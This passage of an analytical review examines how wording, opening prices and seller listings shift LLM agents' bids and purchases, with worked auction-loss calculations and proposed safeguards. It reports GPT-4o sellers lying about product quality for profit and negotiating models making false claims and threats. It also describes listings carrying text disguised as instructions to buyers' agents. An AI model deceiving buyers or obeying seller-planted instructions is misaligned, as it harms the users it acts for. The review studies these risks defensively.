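An experimenter can avoid the problem of a tougher seller by fixing the opening price and giving no anchoring instruction. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) does this for the sale of a camera, with opening prices of $550 and $520 in two conditions. In a third, the buyer makes the first offer.

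| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Increasing the opening price by $30 raised the average final price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40, or between 18 and 49 cents per extra dollar. This is roughly in line with the 33 cents that the split-the-difference rule would produce. The $5.40 increase may be no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

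Oh and colleagues conclude that the buyer may gain from making the first offer. This was true of two models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it made the first offer than when the seller did. A buyer that opens with a poor offer can lose by going first. These models are old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

The score that Oh and colleagues use to rate buyers is itself subject to anchoring. One of its three components is the discount from the seller's opening price as a share of the largest possible discount. For a camera that cost the seller $400, a buyer who pays $450 scores 0.67 on this component if the seller opened at $550, but only 0.58 if the seller opened at $520. A higher opening price therefore improves the buyer's score for the same purchase. Oh and colleagues fitted the components' weights to people's judgements of which negotiation was better, so the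 score may reflect a human tendency to value a discount for its own sake.

### Opening offers that should matter

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared models with a theoretical benchmark that accounts for the information in an opening offer. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units to trade and the total payment. Both know the seller's cost and how much each side loses from delay, but only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offers given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive.

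In this game, a buyer's opening offer is supposed to reveal its demand. High-demand buyers opened with 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers with 41.6. Opening and final terms correlated at 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment, both higher than the figure from NegotiationArena. These correlations are not evidence of bias, because in the benchmark a buyer who proposes first reveals its demand and the seller accepts immediately, so the opening and final terms are identical and the correlation is exactly 1.

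Going first barely affected how buyers and sellers divided the gains from trade. Across nine models, each playing against itself, buyers captured 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when the seller did. Theory predicts a larger gap. If both sides knew the demand, a buyer who proposed first would get (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_Bδ_S) of the gains, where δ_B and δ_S are the fractions of a payoff's value that the buyer and seller keep after a one-round delay. A buyer who proposed second would get δ_B times that share. Averaged over the four pairs of δ values that Liang and Xu used, these formulas give about 47% and 39%, an advantage of about 8 points compared with the observed 1.3. The observed average could hide larger effects in individual models.

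The models departed from the benchmark mainly by dividing the gains too evenly. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer got 40.2% of the gains, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When delay cost the seller much more, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 91%. The models also took about three rounds to agree regardless of who went first, while the benchmark was one round when the buyer opened and 1.5 on average when the seller did.

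Ambitious openings may still help against a different model. In its first offers, Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the gains. Against the leading OpenAI and Alibaba models in the study, it captured 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, more than either of them did in the same role. But Liang and Xu compared models without manipulating their opening offers, so another difference in how Gemini bargains could explain its results.

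### Separating the signal from the bias

Oh and colleagues set the opening price themselves, so the seller's cost did not determine it, but the buyer may still reasonably treat the price as a clue to that cost. If camera sellers whose cost is $400 usually open at $520, and those whose cost is $430 usually open at $550, a buyer who plans to split the gains equally should expect to pay $15 more after seeing the higher price. None of the three Gemini buyers paid more than $14.80 extra, so a sensible inference about cost could explain the whole effect.

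Warning buyers that the seller has inflated its price weakens this explanation, because they have less reason to treat a high number as evidence of a high cost. In the experiment by Takenami and colleagues, warned buyers still paid 15 to 31 points more than in the baseline when both sides used the same model. Either the number or the seller's tougher bargaining still influenced them. QwQ, however, returned to its baseline price, which shows that a buyer could resist both.

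When the buyer is told the seller's cost, the seller's opening offer gives no clue to it. This is the case in the game that Liang and Xu used, where the seller has no private information. But the buyer's best counteroffer may still depend on the offer it rejected, because what the seller infers about demand from the rejection depends on the terms. In the benchmark, for example, a buyer with high demand accepts the seller's first offer and only a buyer with low demand rejects it. If both sides knew the demand as well as the cost, the seller would learn nothing from a rejection, and the best counteroffer would be the same whatever the rejected offer was. In that case, a model whose counteroffer still rose with the rejected price would be anchored.

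A simpler experiment could test this with Dana's lamp. The prompt would state that the lamp cost the seller $10, that a computer drew the opening price at random and that this price would not affect the seller's later offers. A program would play the seller, opening at either $45 or $60 and making the same later offers in both cases. Comparing the buyer's first counteroffers after the two openings would show whether the random number influenced the buyer, and comparing the final prices would show whether the influence lasted.

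## Seller messages in simulated and audited marketplaces

A seller earns more if the wording of a product listing leads a buyer's agent to choose that product. Suppose an agent is comparing two lamps. If one listing truthfully mentions a three-year guarantee, the agent has a good reason to prefer that lamp. Saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the lamp, instead of saying that 1 out of 10 returns it, gives the agent no such reason. A listing can also contain text disguised as an instruction from the buyer or the shop to buy a particular product. The agent should ignore such text, because the seller has no authority over the agent.

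Experimenters often treat all of these messages as manipulation, but an agent that ignored everything a seller wrote would miss a guarantee. False claims are harder to deal with, because an agent that can't check a claim has to decide how far to believe it based on what sellers risk by lying.

### Pricing a sentence

Buecheler and colleagues measure the effect of a seller's sentence by its price-equivalent, the premium at which a model recommends a product with the sentence as often as a matched product without it. In each trial, the model recommended one of the two products. Starting from equal prices, they raised the price of the product with the sentence in seven steps, up to a premium of 26%, while the other price stayed the same.

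Suppose two identical lamps cost $30 each, and a seller adds a sentence to one listing. Dana's agent might respond as follows.

| Premium | Price of the lamp with the sentence | How often the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30.00 | 97% |
| 8% | $32.40 | 79% |
| 12% | $33.60 | 64% |
| 18% | $35.40 | 43% |

The share falls by 21 points between the last two prices, 12% and 18%. It reaches 50% after falling 14 points, two-thirds of the way between those prices, so the price-equivalent is 16%, or $4.80. Buecheler and colleagues use this straight-line method for their main estimates. As a check, they fitted a logistic curve that predicts the share from price and product order. The two methods agreed to within about 3 points wherever the share crossed 50%.

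Models often favour whichever product they see first, so each product carried the sentence in half of the trials, and the product with the sentence appeared first in half of the trials. Testing one sentence took 1,152 trials per model and product category, with 24 repetitions for each combination of six product pairs and eight price levels. The whole audit used 113,472 trials with seven models and covered headphones and coffee machines.

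The price steps show differences that a count of choices misses. At equal prices, GPT-4o always recommended the headphones described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", and it was nearly as likely to recommend headphones whose listing mentioned a printed serial number. But it stopped favoring the headphones with the serial number at a premium of 2.0%, and those with the best-seller claim only at 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The next table gives price-equivalents for headphones with three of the models.

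| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 out of 10 keep it (the rival's listing: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

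GPT-4o responded to the meaning of some of the sentences. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%. Changing "25% of shoppers" to "1 in 4 shoppers" had no effect.

A 12.9% premium is nearly twice what the honest best-seller line was worth in the earlier example, but it isn't necessarily too high, because the audit doesn't specify how informative its own line is. The sentences about keeping and returning the product justify no premium, yet GPT-4o accepted one of 22.3%. At that premium, a buyer choosing between two equivalent pairs, the cheaper priced at $130, would lose about $29 each time the agent picked the more expensive one. With coffee machines, GPT-4o still preferred the positive wording at the largest premium tested.

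A price-equivalent depends on both how attractive a sentence is and how sensitive the model is to price. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet strongly favoured the product that experts recommended, but it is so price-sensitive that it abandoned the product at a premium of 1.6%. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price. This is weak evidence of the sentences' appeal, because the model also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when neither listing had an extra sentence and the price gap was 10%.

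An added sentence can also change how much price affects the model's recommendations. In the fitted curves, each extra percentage point of premium cut the odds of a recommendation by about two-thirds with no added sentence, about a quarter with the 10,000-customer claim, and about a tenth with the sentences about keeping and returning.

Buecheler and colleagues warn that the exact figures depend on the prompt. When they rephrased the question in four equivalent ways, the premiums for strong sentences moved by up to about 8 points, and two of these sentences swapped places in the ranking. Estimates for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. With TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, the same claim was worth 2.0% when the listings arrived as plain text and 10.8% when they arrived as structured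 data. Buecheler and colleagues also caution that a price-equivalent is not a willingness to pay. Measuring willingness to pay would require specifying a user with a budget and preferences, and giving the model a reason to report them truthfully.

### Shops with more than two identical products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, and asked the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories.

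They then fitted a conditional logit, which gives each product a score and makes its chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to that score. For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 0.802 to the score, and multiplying the price by *m* subtracts 1.612 × ln *m*. The two effects cancel when ln *m* = 0.802/1.612, or *m* = 1.65, so the badge offsets a 65% higher price. The table applies this conversion to other changes. Negative figures are the price cuts needed to offset a disadvantage.

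| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

These premiums are much larger than those in the headphone audit, most clearly for position. Buecheler and colleagues found that being first was worth at most 3.2% with models that respond normally to price, while a place in the top row of this shop was worth about a doubling of the price for two of the three models. Part of the reason is probably that the products in the shop differed, and an agent needs a much larger price gap to switch between different products than between identical ones. The shop premiums are also extrapolated. Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes small enough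 not to transform the market, so a premium of 138% is probably far outside the range they tested.

The same cue can therefore have very different price-equivalents for the same product in different shops. The figures are useful for ranking cues within one experiment, but a seller couldn't use them to set a price elsewhere.

All three models penalised sponsored products, which suggests that they discount labelled advertising. Their response to the "Overall Pick" badge is harder to judge. The experiment assigned the badge at random, but the models had no way of knowing this and could reasonably have treated a badge from the shop as evidence of quality. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced the position effect. Adding an instruction to prioritise price reduced the effect of the badge.

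Allouah and colleagues also tested how much market share a seller could gain by changing only a product's description. A second model saw the page and each product's market share, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the 24 combinations of product and model showed no significant change, but in a quarter of them the share rose by 9 to 24 points. These gains don't show whether buyers were worse off, because a rewrite could have made a product's real advantages easier to notice.

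Buyers clearly lost money in a simpler test. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o failed to choose it in more than 25% of trials. The loss was only 1% of the price, but it occurred without any seller trying to influence the agent.

### Ten sentences on a shopping site

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested a larger set of models with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent reads it. The agent visited a copy of an online shop, compared two similar products and put one in its cart. ABxLab placed one of ten sentences below the title of the first or second product, or added no sentence. The test used 50 pairs of products and 17 models, and the whole study included more than 80,000 trials.

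Some of the ten sentences are what most people would call persuasion, such as "This product is a best seller!" Others describe real differences. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item for someone who wants two, and a warning that a product can't be returned is a good reason to avoid it. The largest effect came from a sentence saying that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick, which would be useful evidence if true. The average effect across the ten sentences therefore doesn't measure bias.

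The sentences mattered most when the products were hardest to tell apart. They raised the chance that OpenAI's o3 chose a product by 7.7 percentage points with the original prices and ratings, and by 48.4 points when ABxLab equalised both. For GPT-4o, the effect rose from 30.7 to 62.1 points. An agent that sees two products as equal still has to pick one, and the buyer loses little from its following a recommendation if the products really are equal. The largest shifts may therefore be among the least harmful to the buyer. Cherep and colleagues did not assign the products a value to the buyer, so the loss can't be calculated.

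Cherep and colleagues also gave 30 people the same choices with the original prices and ratings. The sentences raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 points, and they conclude that agents are much more susceptible than humans. This holds for eight of the 17 models when comparing only the effect of the sentences on the same trials. The other nine moved by less than 9.9 points, and one of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always chose whichever product it viewed first. Agents reacted much more strongly to ratings than people did. A higher rating raised the chance of selection by more than 30 points for about 14 of the models, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points for people.

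When the ratings were equal, most models in this experiment strongly preferred the cheaper product. But in a separate test that varied the size of the price gap, even making one product twice as expensive as the other had only a modest effect on the choice. Cherep and colleagues infer that small gaps trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response and that larger ones add little. A price-equivalent isn't meaningful for a model that responds only to which product is cheaper, because a one-cent premium would have nearly the same effect as a $10 premium.

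The user's instructions could override the seller's text. In the six models that Cherep and colleagues tested, the added sentences had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When the prompt said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the sentences almost every time and largely ignored price and rating.

### Sellers that can lie

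In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o plays both the sellers and the buyers. Each seller privately decides whether to make a high-quality or low-quality product and which quality to advertise, and the platform sets the price according to the advertised quality. Honest sellers earn $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who sells a low-quality item as high-quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4.

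In one version of the market, where only buyers' ratings discouraged lying, sellers misrepresented the product in about 46 of 357 purchases per run. In another version, a seller could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a worse product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which would leave the seller with a $2 loss and the buyer $3 better off. Misrepresented purchases fell to 14 of 462. Total buyer utility, the value of the goods minus what buyers paid and adjusted for challenges, rose from 776 to 1,485.

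Fewer deceptions explain only a small part of that gain. Avoiding about 32 losses of $4 saves buyers about $127, and deposits from challenged sellers could add at most about $100. Most of the remaining gain of nearly $500 must come from more and better honest trades. This suggests that unreliable claims hurt buyers even when nobody deceives them, because buyers can't tell which sellers are worth buying from.

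The experiment shows GPT-4o lying for profit without being told to. It can't show how common lying would be in a real market, because the platform's fixed prices made lying the most profitable choice whenever there was no deposit. Each condition also had only five runs. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and added messages about price wars, fees or debts, false sales in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run, although the added pressure should have increased cheating. Letting sellers communicate may have changed their behaviour on its own, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the added messages.

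### Sellers that talk

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The customers want particular dishes and amenities, or particular services from a contractor. A customer's utility is the order's value minus its price. The value is twice the average price if the order meets every requirement, and zero otherwise.

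Suppose a customer wants a meal at a restaurant with parking. The meal costs $20 on average and is worth $40 to them. If the cheapest suitable restaurant charges $17, the customer gains $23 by ordering there. A sales message that moves the order to a suitable restaurant charging $22 costs them $5. A message that moves it to a $15 restaurant without parking costs them $38, because they lose the $23 gain and pay $15 for something worth nothing to them. In this market, a misleading claim about whether a product meets the customer's needs does much more damage than a flattering description of a suitable product.

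Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents came close to the best possible result when the search showed them the best-matching businesses. But with 100 search results instead of three, total customer utility fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than quality did. A seller could therefore gain an advantage by replying first, without writing a persuasive message.

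To test persuasion, the researchers wrote restaurant descriptions with invented awards, invented customer reviews or frightening claims about competitors. Other descriptions contained text that posed as an instruction to the agent. One of these also made false claims about rival restaurants, so an agent that avoided the rivals may have obeyed the instruction or believed the claims. The two problems need different remedies, because an agent that obeys the instruction has mistaken a seller's text for its user's instructions, while one that believes the claims needs a way to check them.

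Bargaining gives sellers and buyers more chances to apply pressure. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised emotional tactics for the buyer, so the seller bears the loss. Before each message, the prompt tells the buyer that it feels angry, happy or one of five other emotions. The software tries many sequences of emotions, keeps those that earn larger savings in fewer rounds, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. Long and colleagues tested the resulting sequences in 20 negotiations over second-hand and new goods, with every pairing of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

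Buyers with optimised emotions saved more than buyers with a constant emotion or none in all nine pairings. Constant anger or disgust often lowered the price too, but negative emotions also made more negotiations fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded least as a seller. The software developed the optimised buyers' tactics against the same opponents they faced in the test, so their advantage might shrink against a new one. An instruction to feel angry could also make the buyer hold out longer, and the same problem affected the experiment in which sellers received advice on anchoring.

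The sellers in these negotiations also used pressure tactics. Some threatened to raise the price if the buyer didn't commit soon, and some made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Long and colleagues attribute this to their optimisation, but they optimised only the buyers and gave the sellers no emotional instructions, so the tactics may be what these models do by default when asked to sell. The paper gives examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show how often this happened or what it cost buyers.

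*What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) combines a sales pitch, questions from the buyer, a purchase decision, after-sales support and a review in one simulation. The seller's persona can be assertive or passive, friendly or reserved, and rational or emotional. The buyer's persona can be picky or easygoing, and sensitive to price or not. Human judges compared pairs of texts by sellers with opposite traits and identified the intended trait in 84% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the trait and the model.

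The judges' success shows that the personas are visible in the text, but real customers may not respond to them as the simulated buyers do. One reason for doubt is that in a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions that Buecheler and colleagues cite, the best prompted language model predicted only about 12% of shoppers' next actions. The simulation's main measures, such as purchases and revenue, also reflect the seller's success more than the buyer's. An assertive pitch could raise revenue by persuading people to buy things they didn't need or by helping them find things they wanted.

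### Evidence from products in use

Companies already offer agents that can buy things. Allouah and colleagues mention that OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. But the experiments above ran in shops that researchers built or copied, and the three shopping-agent experiments with detailed marketplaces used models from 2025 or earlier.

The closest evidence from deployed products concerns search assistants, which recommend products but don't buy them. Buecheler and colleagues cite Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), who found that specially written web pages could make these assistants promote one seller's products and disparage competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of their products less often. This is weak evidence about shopping agents, because with a search assistant a person still makes the purchase and might notice that something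 is wrong.

The same work points to a general limit of audits, which measure what one seller gains by adding a sentence while its rival's listing stays the same. If both lamps in Dana's shop came with the claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep them, the claim could no longer favour either one. The first seller to use a sentence may therefore gain a lot even if the effect on the whole market is small or, as with the search assistants, all the sellers end up worse off.

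Audit results can also go out of date quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top, and market shares changed substantially. A seller that had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost its advantage even though the page had not changed.

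Shops could gather better evidence by randomising whether a sentence appears on real listings and recording what visiting agents buy, what they pay and how often customers return the product. If customers keep the products that a sentence leads their agents to buy, the sentence probably contained useful information rather than empty persuasion.

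## When a shifted bid costs money, and who gains

A model whose bid depends on the wording is inconsistent, but someone else can exploit it only if they control part of the text the model reads, know in advance which way a change will move the bid, and make money from that movement. Suppose Dana's agent bids more for lamps with high lot numbers. An auction house that notices the pattern can profit by choosing the numbers, but a rival bidder can't, because rivals don't number the lots.

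Sellers can learn in advance which way a wording shifts bids more easily with models than with people, because they can often rent the model their customers use, try many wordings and post the one that works best. Suppose rewordings move a bid up or down with no obvious pattern, and the effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $2. The best of 20 wordings will then raise the bid by about $3.70 on average. A seller can therefore exploit sensitivity that looks like noise, provided that the effects found in the test persist. They may not, because providers update their models and a seller may not know which model a customer uses. The claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, for example, strongly influenced GPT-4o but not Llama 3.3 70B.

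### The cost of a wrong bid in a second-price auction

Dana values the lamp at $30. This time, suppose she faces two rivals who bid their values truthfully, and each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, which is close to the setup that Zhu and colleagues used. The chance that both rivals bid below *m* is (*m*/50)², so the density of the highest rival bid is 2*m*/2500. If Dana bids her value *v*, her expected gain is

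∫₀ᵛ (*v* − *m*) × (2*m*/2500) d*m* = *v*³/7500,

which is $3.60 when *v* is $30.

If she bids *d* dollars too little, the mistake matters only when the highest rival bid falls between *v* − *d* and *v*. She then misses a lamp that she could have had for less than it is worth to her. If she bids *d* dollars too much, the mistake matters only when the highest rival bid falls between *v* and *v* + *d*, because she then wins and pays too much. Adding up these cases gives

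loss from underbidding = (*v**d*² − 2*d*³/3)/2500

loss from overbidding = (*v**d*² + 2*d*³/3)/2500

(The overbidding formula holds as long as her bid stays below $50.)

A bid of $27 costs Dana about 10 cents per auction, or 3% of her expected gain. It changes the result in only 6.8% of auctions, and in those she forgoes $1.47 on average. Doubling the error to $6 raises the expected cost to about 37 cents, because the error changes the result roughly twice as often and loses her roughly twice as much each time. For small errors, the expected loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the error.

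When Zhu and colleagues described the second-price rule in terms of a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5 underbid by an average of $8.70. An underbid of that size would cost Dana about 73 cents. Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by an average of $8.40 with the daring persona, and an overbid of that size would cost her about $1.00, more than a quarter of her expected gain.

Because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, the average error doesn't determine the average loss. If Dana always underbids by $3.20, she loses about 11 cents per auction. If she bids correctly four times out of five and underbids by $16 the fifth time, her average error is the same but she loses about 40 cents per auction. Zhu and colleagues found occasional large errors like this under the standard rules, with some bids $10 to $20 away from value. An evaluator who has the individual bids should therefore calculate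 the loss for each one before averaging.

### Who gets the money

Dana's bid also affects the other participants. The table shows the expected result for everyone in the same auction.

| Dana's bid | Dana's gain | Seller's revenue | Rivals' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.30 | $2.87 | $23.16 | $10.17 |
| $27.00 | $3.50 | $26.00 | $7.34 |
| $30.00 | $3.60 | $27.47 | $5.87 |
| $33.00 | $3.48 | $28.86 | $4.47 |
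| $38.40 | $2.60 | $31.06 | $2.27 |

An overbid of $3 costs Dana 12 cents on average and brings the seller $1.40. The seller gains more than Dana loses because her bid sets the price whenever it is the second-highest, and each extra dollar she bids then raises the price by a dollar. With a bid of $30, this happens 48% of the time. Suppose a sales message persuades Dana's agent to bid $38 instead of $30, and the highest bidder is a rival who values the lamp at $40. The rival then pays $38 instead of $30, and Dana loses nothing.

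The rivals together lose exactly what the seller gains, so exploiting one bidder's agent can cost other bidders money. Dana may have little reason to fix her agent, and a rival with a perfect agent can protect itself from hers only by not bidding. An audit that only compares Dana's results before and after the message would find a loss of 12 cents and miss most of the money that changed hands.

The effect on bidders is much larger if they all make the same error, which could happen if they use the same model and read the same text. With three truthful bidders, the highest value averages $37.50 and the second-highest $25, so on average the seller earns $25 and the winner gains $12.50. If a message makes all three bid $3 too much, the same bidder wins but pays $3 more. Each bidder's expected gain falls by $1, from $4.17 to $3.17, whereas it would fall by only about 10 cents for a bidder who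 made the error alone.

When all the bidders underbid by the same amount, the same bidder wins but pays less, and the seller bears the loss. On average, the four older models that Zhu and colleagues tested underbid by $2.67. If every bidder did this, the seller would lose about $2.67 of its $24.50 in expected revenue, or 11%. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average underbid to $1.53, which would return about $1.14 to the seller. Understanding the rule better would therefore leave bidders worse off as a group, although each one would still do best to bid its value.

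An auction house that serves such bidders therefore has a financial reason to explain the rules clearly. But if its bidders tend to overbid, as the people in Kagel and Levin's experiment did, a clear explanation would reduce its revenue.

### When the bid is the price

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so an inflated bid raises the price she pays. With the same two rivals, who now each bid two-thirds of their value, Dana's best bid is $20 and her expected gain is again $3.60. Bidding $17 costs her 22 cents, about twice the cost of a $3 underbid in the second-price auction. Bidding $23 costs her 27 cents and gains the seller $1.25. Dana's loss is modest because winning more often partly offsets the extra $3 she pays when she would have won anyway.

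If a message raises everyone's bid by $3, nobody wins more often and the winner pays $3 more. The two reminder clauses in Fish and colleagues' repeated first-price auctions shifted bids in this way.

Extra wins partly offset the loss from overbidding in an auction, but bargaining has no such offset because the buyer has no rival to outbid. A buyer who agrees to a price $10 higher than necessary loses $10, and the seller gains $10. The loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square. In the camera negotiations that Oh and colleagues ran, a higher opening price raised the final price by up to $14.80. A shift of that size in a second-price bid would usually not change what the bidder pays.

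A sentence that a seller adds to a product listing affects which item the buyer gets, but at first the price stays the same. Suppose the seller in the earlier lamp example pays $20 for each lamp and sells it for $30. Without the added sentence, Dana's agent picks each of the two identical lamps half the time, and the seller earns $5 per visit on average. With it, the agent picks the seller's lamp 97% of the time, and the seller earns $9.70. The competing seller bears the whole loss, since Dana pays $30 either way.

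Raising the price by 8% would increase the seller's profit by only another 10 cents, to $9.80, because the agent would pick the lamp less often. It would cost Dana about $1.90 per visit. If the lamp cost the seller $28, the most profitable of the prices in the earlier example would be 12% above the competitor's, and Dana would lose about $2.30 per visit. So persuasive text can cost buyers more where margins are thin. A price-equivalent shows how much a seller could charge before losing half its sales, which is usually not the most profitable price.

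### Which findings amount to exploitability

The table applies the three conditions to findings from this and earlier sections.

| Finding | Who would control the text | Who gains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious persona lowers second-price bids | The bidder's own side | Rivals | A costly mistake, but not exploitable by outsiders |
| "Price to win" wording lowers some models' bids | The auction house | Rivals | Inconsistent; the auction house loses |
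| A reminder about winning raises first-price bids | The bidder's side in the experiment | The seller | Exploitable if a marketplace supplies the instructions |
| Changing the payoff units changes cooperation | Whoever states the payoffs | Not tested | Inconsistent |
| A higher opening price raises the final price | The seller | The seller | Exploitable, unless the price is a fair clue to cost |
| "9 out of 10 keep it" beats "1 out of 10 returns it" | The seller | The seller | Exploitable |

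The daring persona is the user's own mistake if the user wrote it. But if a shopping platform that earns a commission on each sale offers it as a default, the platform profits from every bid the persona inflates. Users who adopt a ready-made agent should therefore find out who wrote its instructions and how that party earns its money.

### Reasons to expect small losses

The strongest reason for optimism is that the second-price rule makes small errors nearly harmless. By the formula above, bidding $1 too low costs Dana just over one cent. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran sealed auctions of this type with two models, 30 times each. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of runs, but its bids were close to its value and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

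*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) seems to contradict this. It argues that truthful reporting can be strictly worse than misreporting for language models in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a family that includes the second-price auction. The proof assumes that the model's valuation depends on the prompt. This may describe a model that acts for itself, but Dana's agent acts for Dana, and the lamp is worth $30 to her however the prompt describes it. If the agent bids as though it were worth $38, it has mistaken her value, and $30 is still her best bid. The argument does identify a real limit, though, because the auction rule protects a bidder who reports the right value but doesn't ensure that the agent reports it.

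Newer models also bid closer to their value under the standard rules. The bids of the four that Zhu and colleagues tested were on average three cents away, an error that would cost Dana about a thousandth of a cent. But two of the four bid much worse under the "price to win" wording, so good play under one description doesn't guarantee good play under another. Zhu and colleagues also didn't try to find a wording that would mislead the models in that test. They have run two further tests with false statements about the safety of bidding, but have not yet released the results.

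Wording can also help bidders, as the explanation of the payment rule did, so not all sensitivity to wording is a defect. A model that ignored all text to avoid being misled could not learn from a good explanation. The benefit is less reassuring when the other party chooses the text, because that party will use whichever wording suits it.

These points suggest that a bidder who knows their value in a second-price auction has little to lose by using one of today's better models. They apply much less to bargaining and shopping, where most agents that buy things for people are likely to operate.

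### Computing the number outside the model

When the auction rule is known, the most complete remedy is to have code set the bid instead of the model. In a second-price auction with a known value, one line of code can submit that value as the bid, and wording can't change it. A first-price formula needs an assumption about rivals, but a program can apply that assumption consistently too.

The program still has to know which auction it is in. If Dana uses the first-price formula in a second-price auction, she bids $20 and loses 93 cents of her expected $3.60. If she bids her value in a first-price auction, she loses the whole $3.60. Claude Sonnet 5 made the first error in 145 plans under the "price to win" wording, where it correctly derived the best first-price bid for an auction that was not first-price. A platform could prevent this by publishing the payment rule as a standard code that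 software can read, so that the model doesn't have to work it out from a paragraph.

Some evidence for this approach comes from bargaining. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had a program generate the buyer's offers while the model only wrote the sentences around them. The buyer's deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and profits increased about tenfold. The 2024 models may have been unusually bad buyers, so a current model would probably gain less. The result also combines protection from manipulation with the benefit of a sensible schedule of offers, which helps even when nobody is trying to manipulate the buyer.

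A seller can't directly influence a bid that a formula sets, but can influence the formula's inputs. If Dana doesn't know what a second-hand lamp is worth, for example, her agent has to estimate its value, and the seller can influence that estimate.

### Keeping seller text away from the buyer's limit

The agent could estimate a product's value before it reads any sales message. One copy of the model would read the user's request and set a price limit, and another would extract facts from the listing, such as the length of the guarantee, into fixed fields. A program would then compare the offers. This design keeps the guarantee but drops the claim that the product is a bestseller, unless the user has decided that sales figures matter. It would not stop a seller from lying about the guarantee.

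The buyer's limit should also stay out of the conversation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) gave buyers a maximum budget in the prompt and repeatedly told them not to exceed it. Some still went over budget or paid more than the list price, and some offers moved towards a disclosed budget even when it was above the list price. Similarly, some buyers in NegotiationArena offered more than the asking price when their own maximum was very high. A program that blocks any payment above the limit would prevent overspending without the number having to appear in the prompt. The model would then need another guide to a good offer, such as a target price.

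Albayaydh and Zhao tested a related safeguard in bargaining. They compared free conversation, a structured exchange of offers, and a structured exchange in which software checked each message against the rules before passing it on. The checks reduced the variation in results for both models. Structure alone raised the share of successful negotiations to 100%, but only from about 97% for one model and 93.3% for the other in free conversation. An earlier analysis had shown a much larger benefit because the program that read the answers had missed some agreements. A check of this kind can confirm that a bid is a valid number below the limit, but not that it is a good bid.

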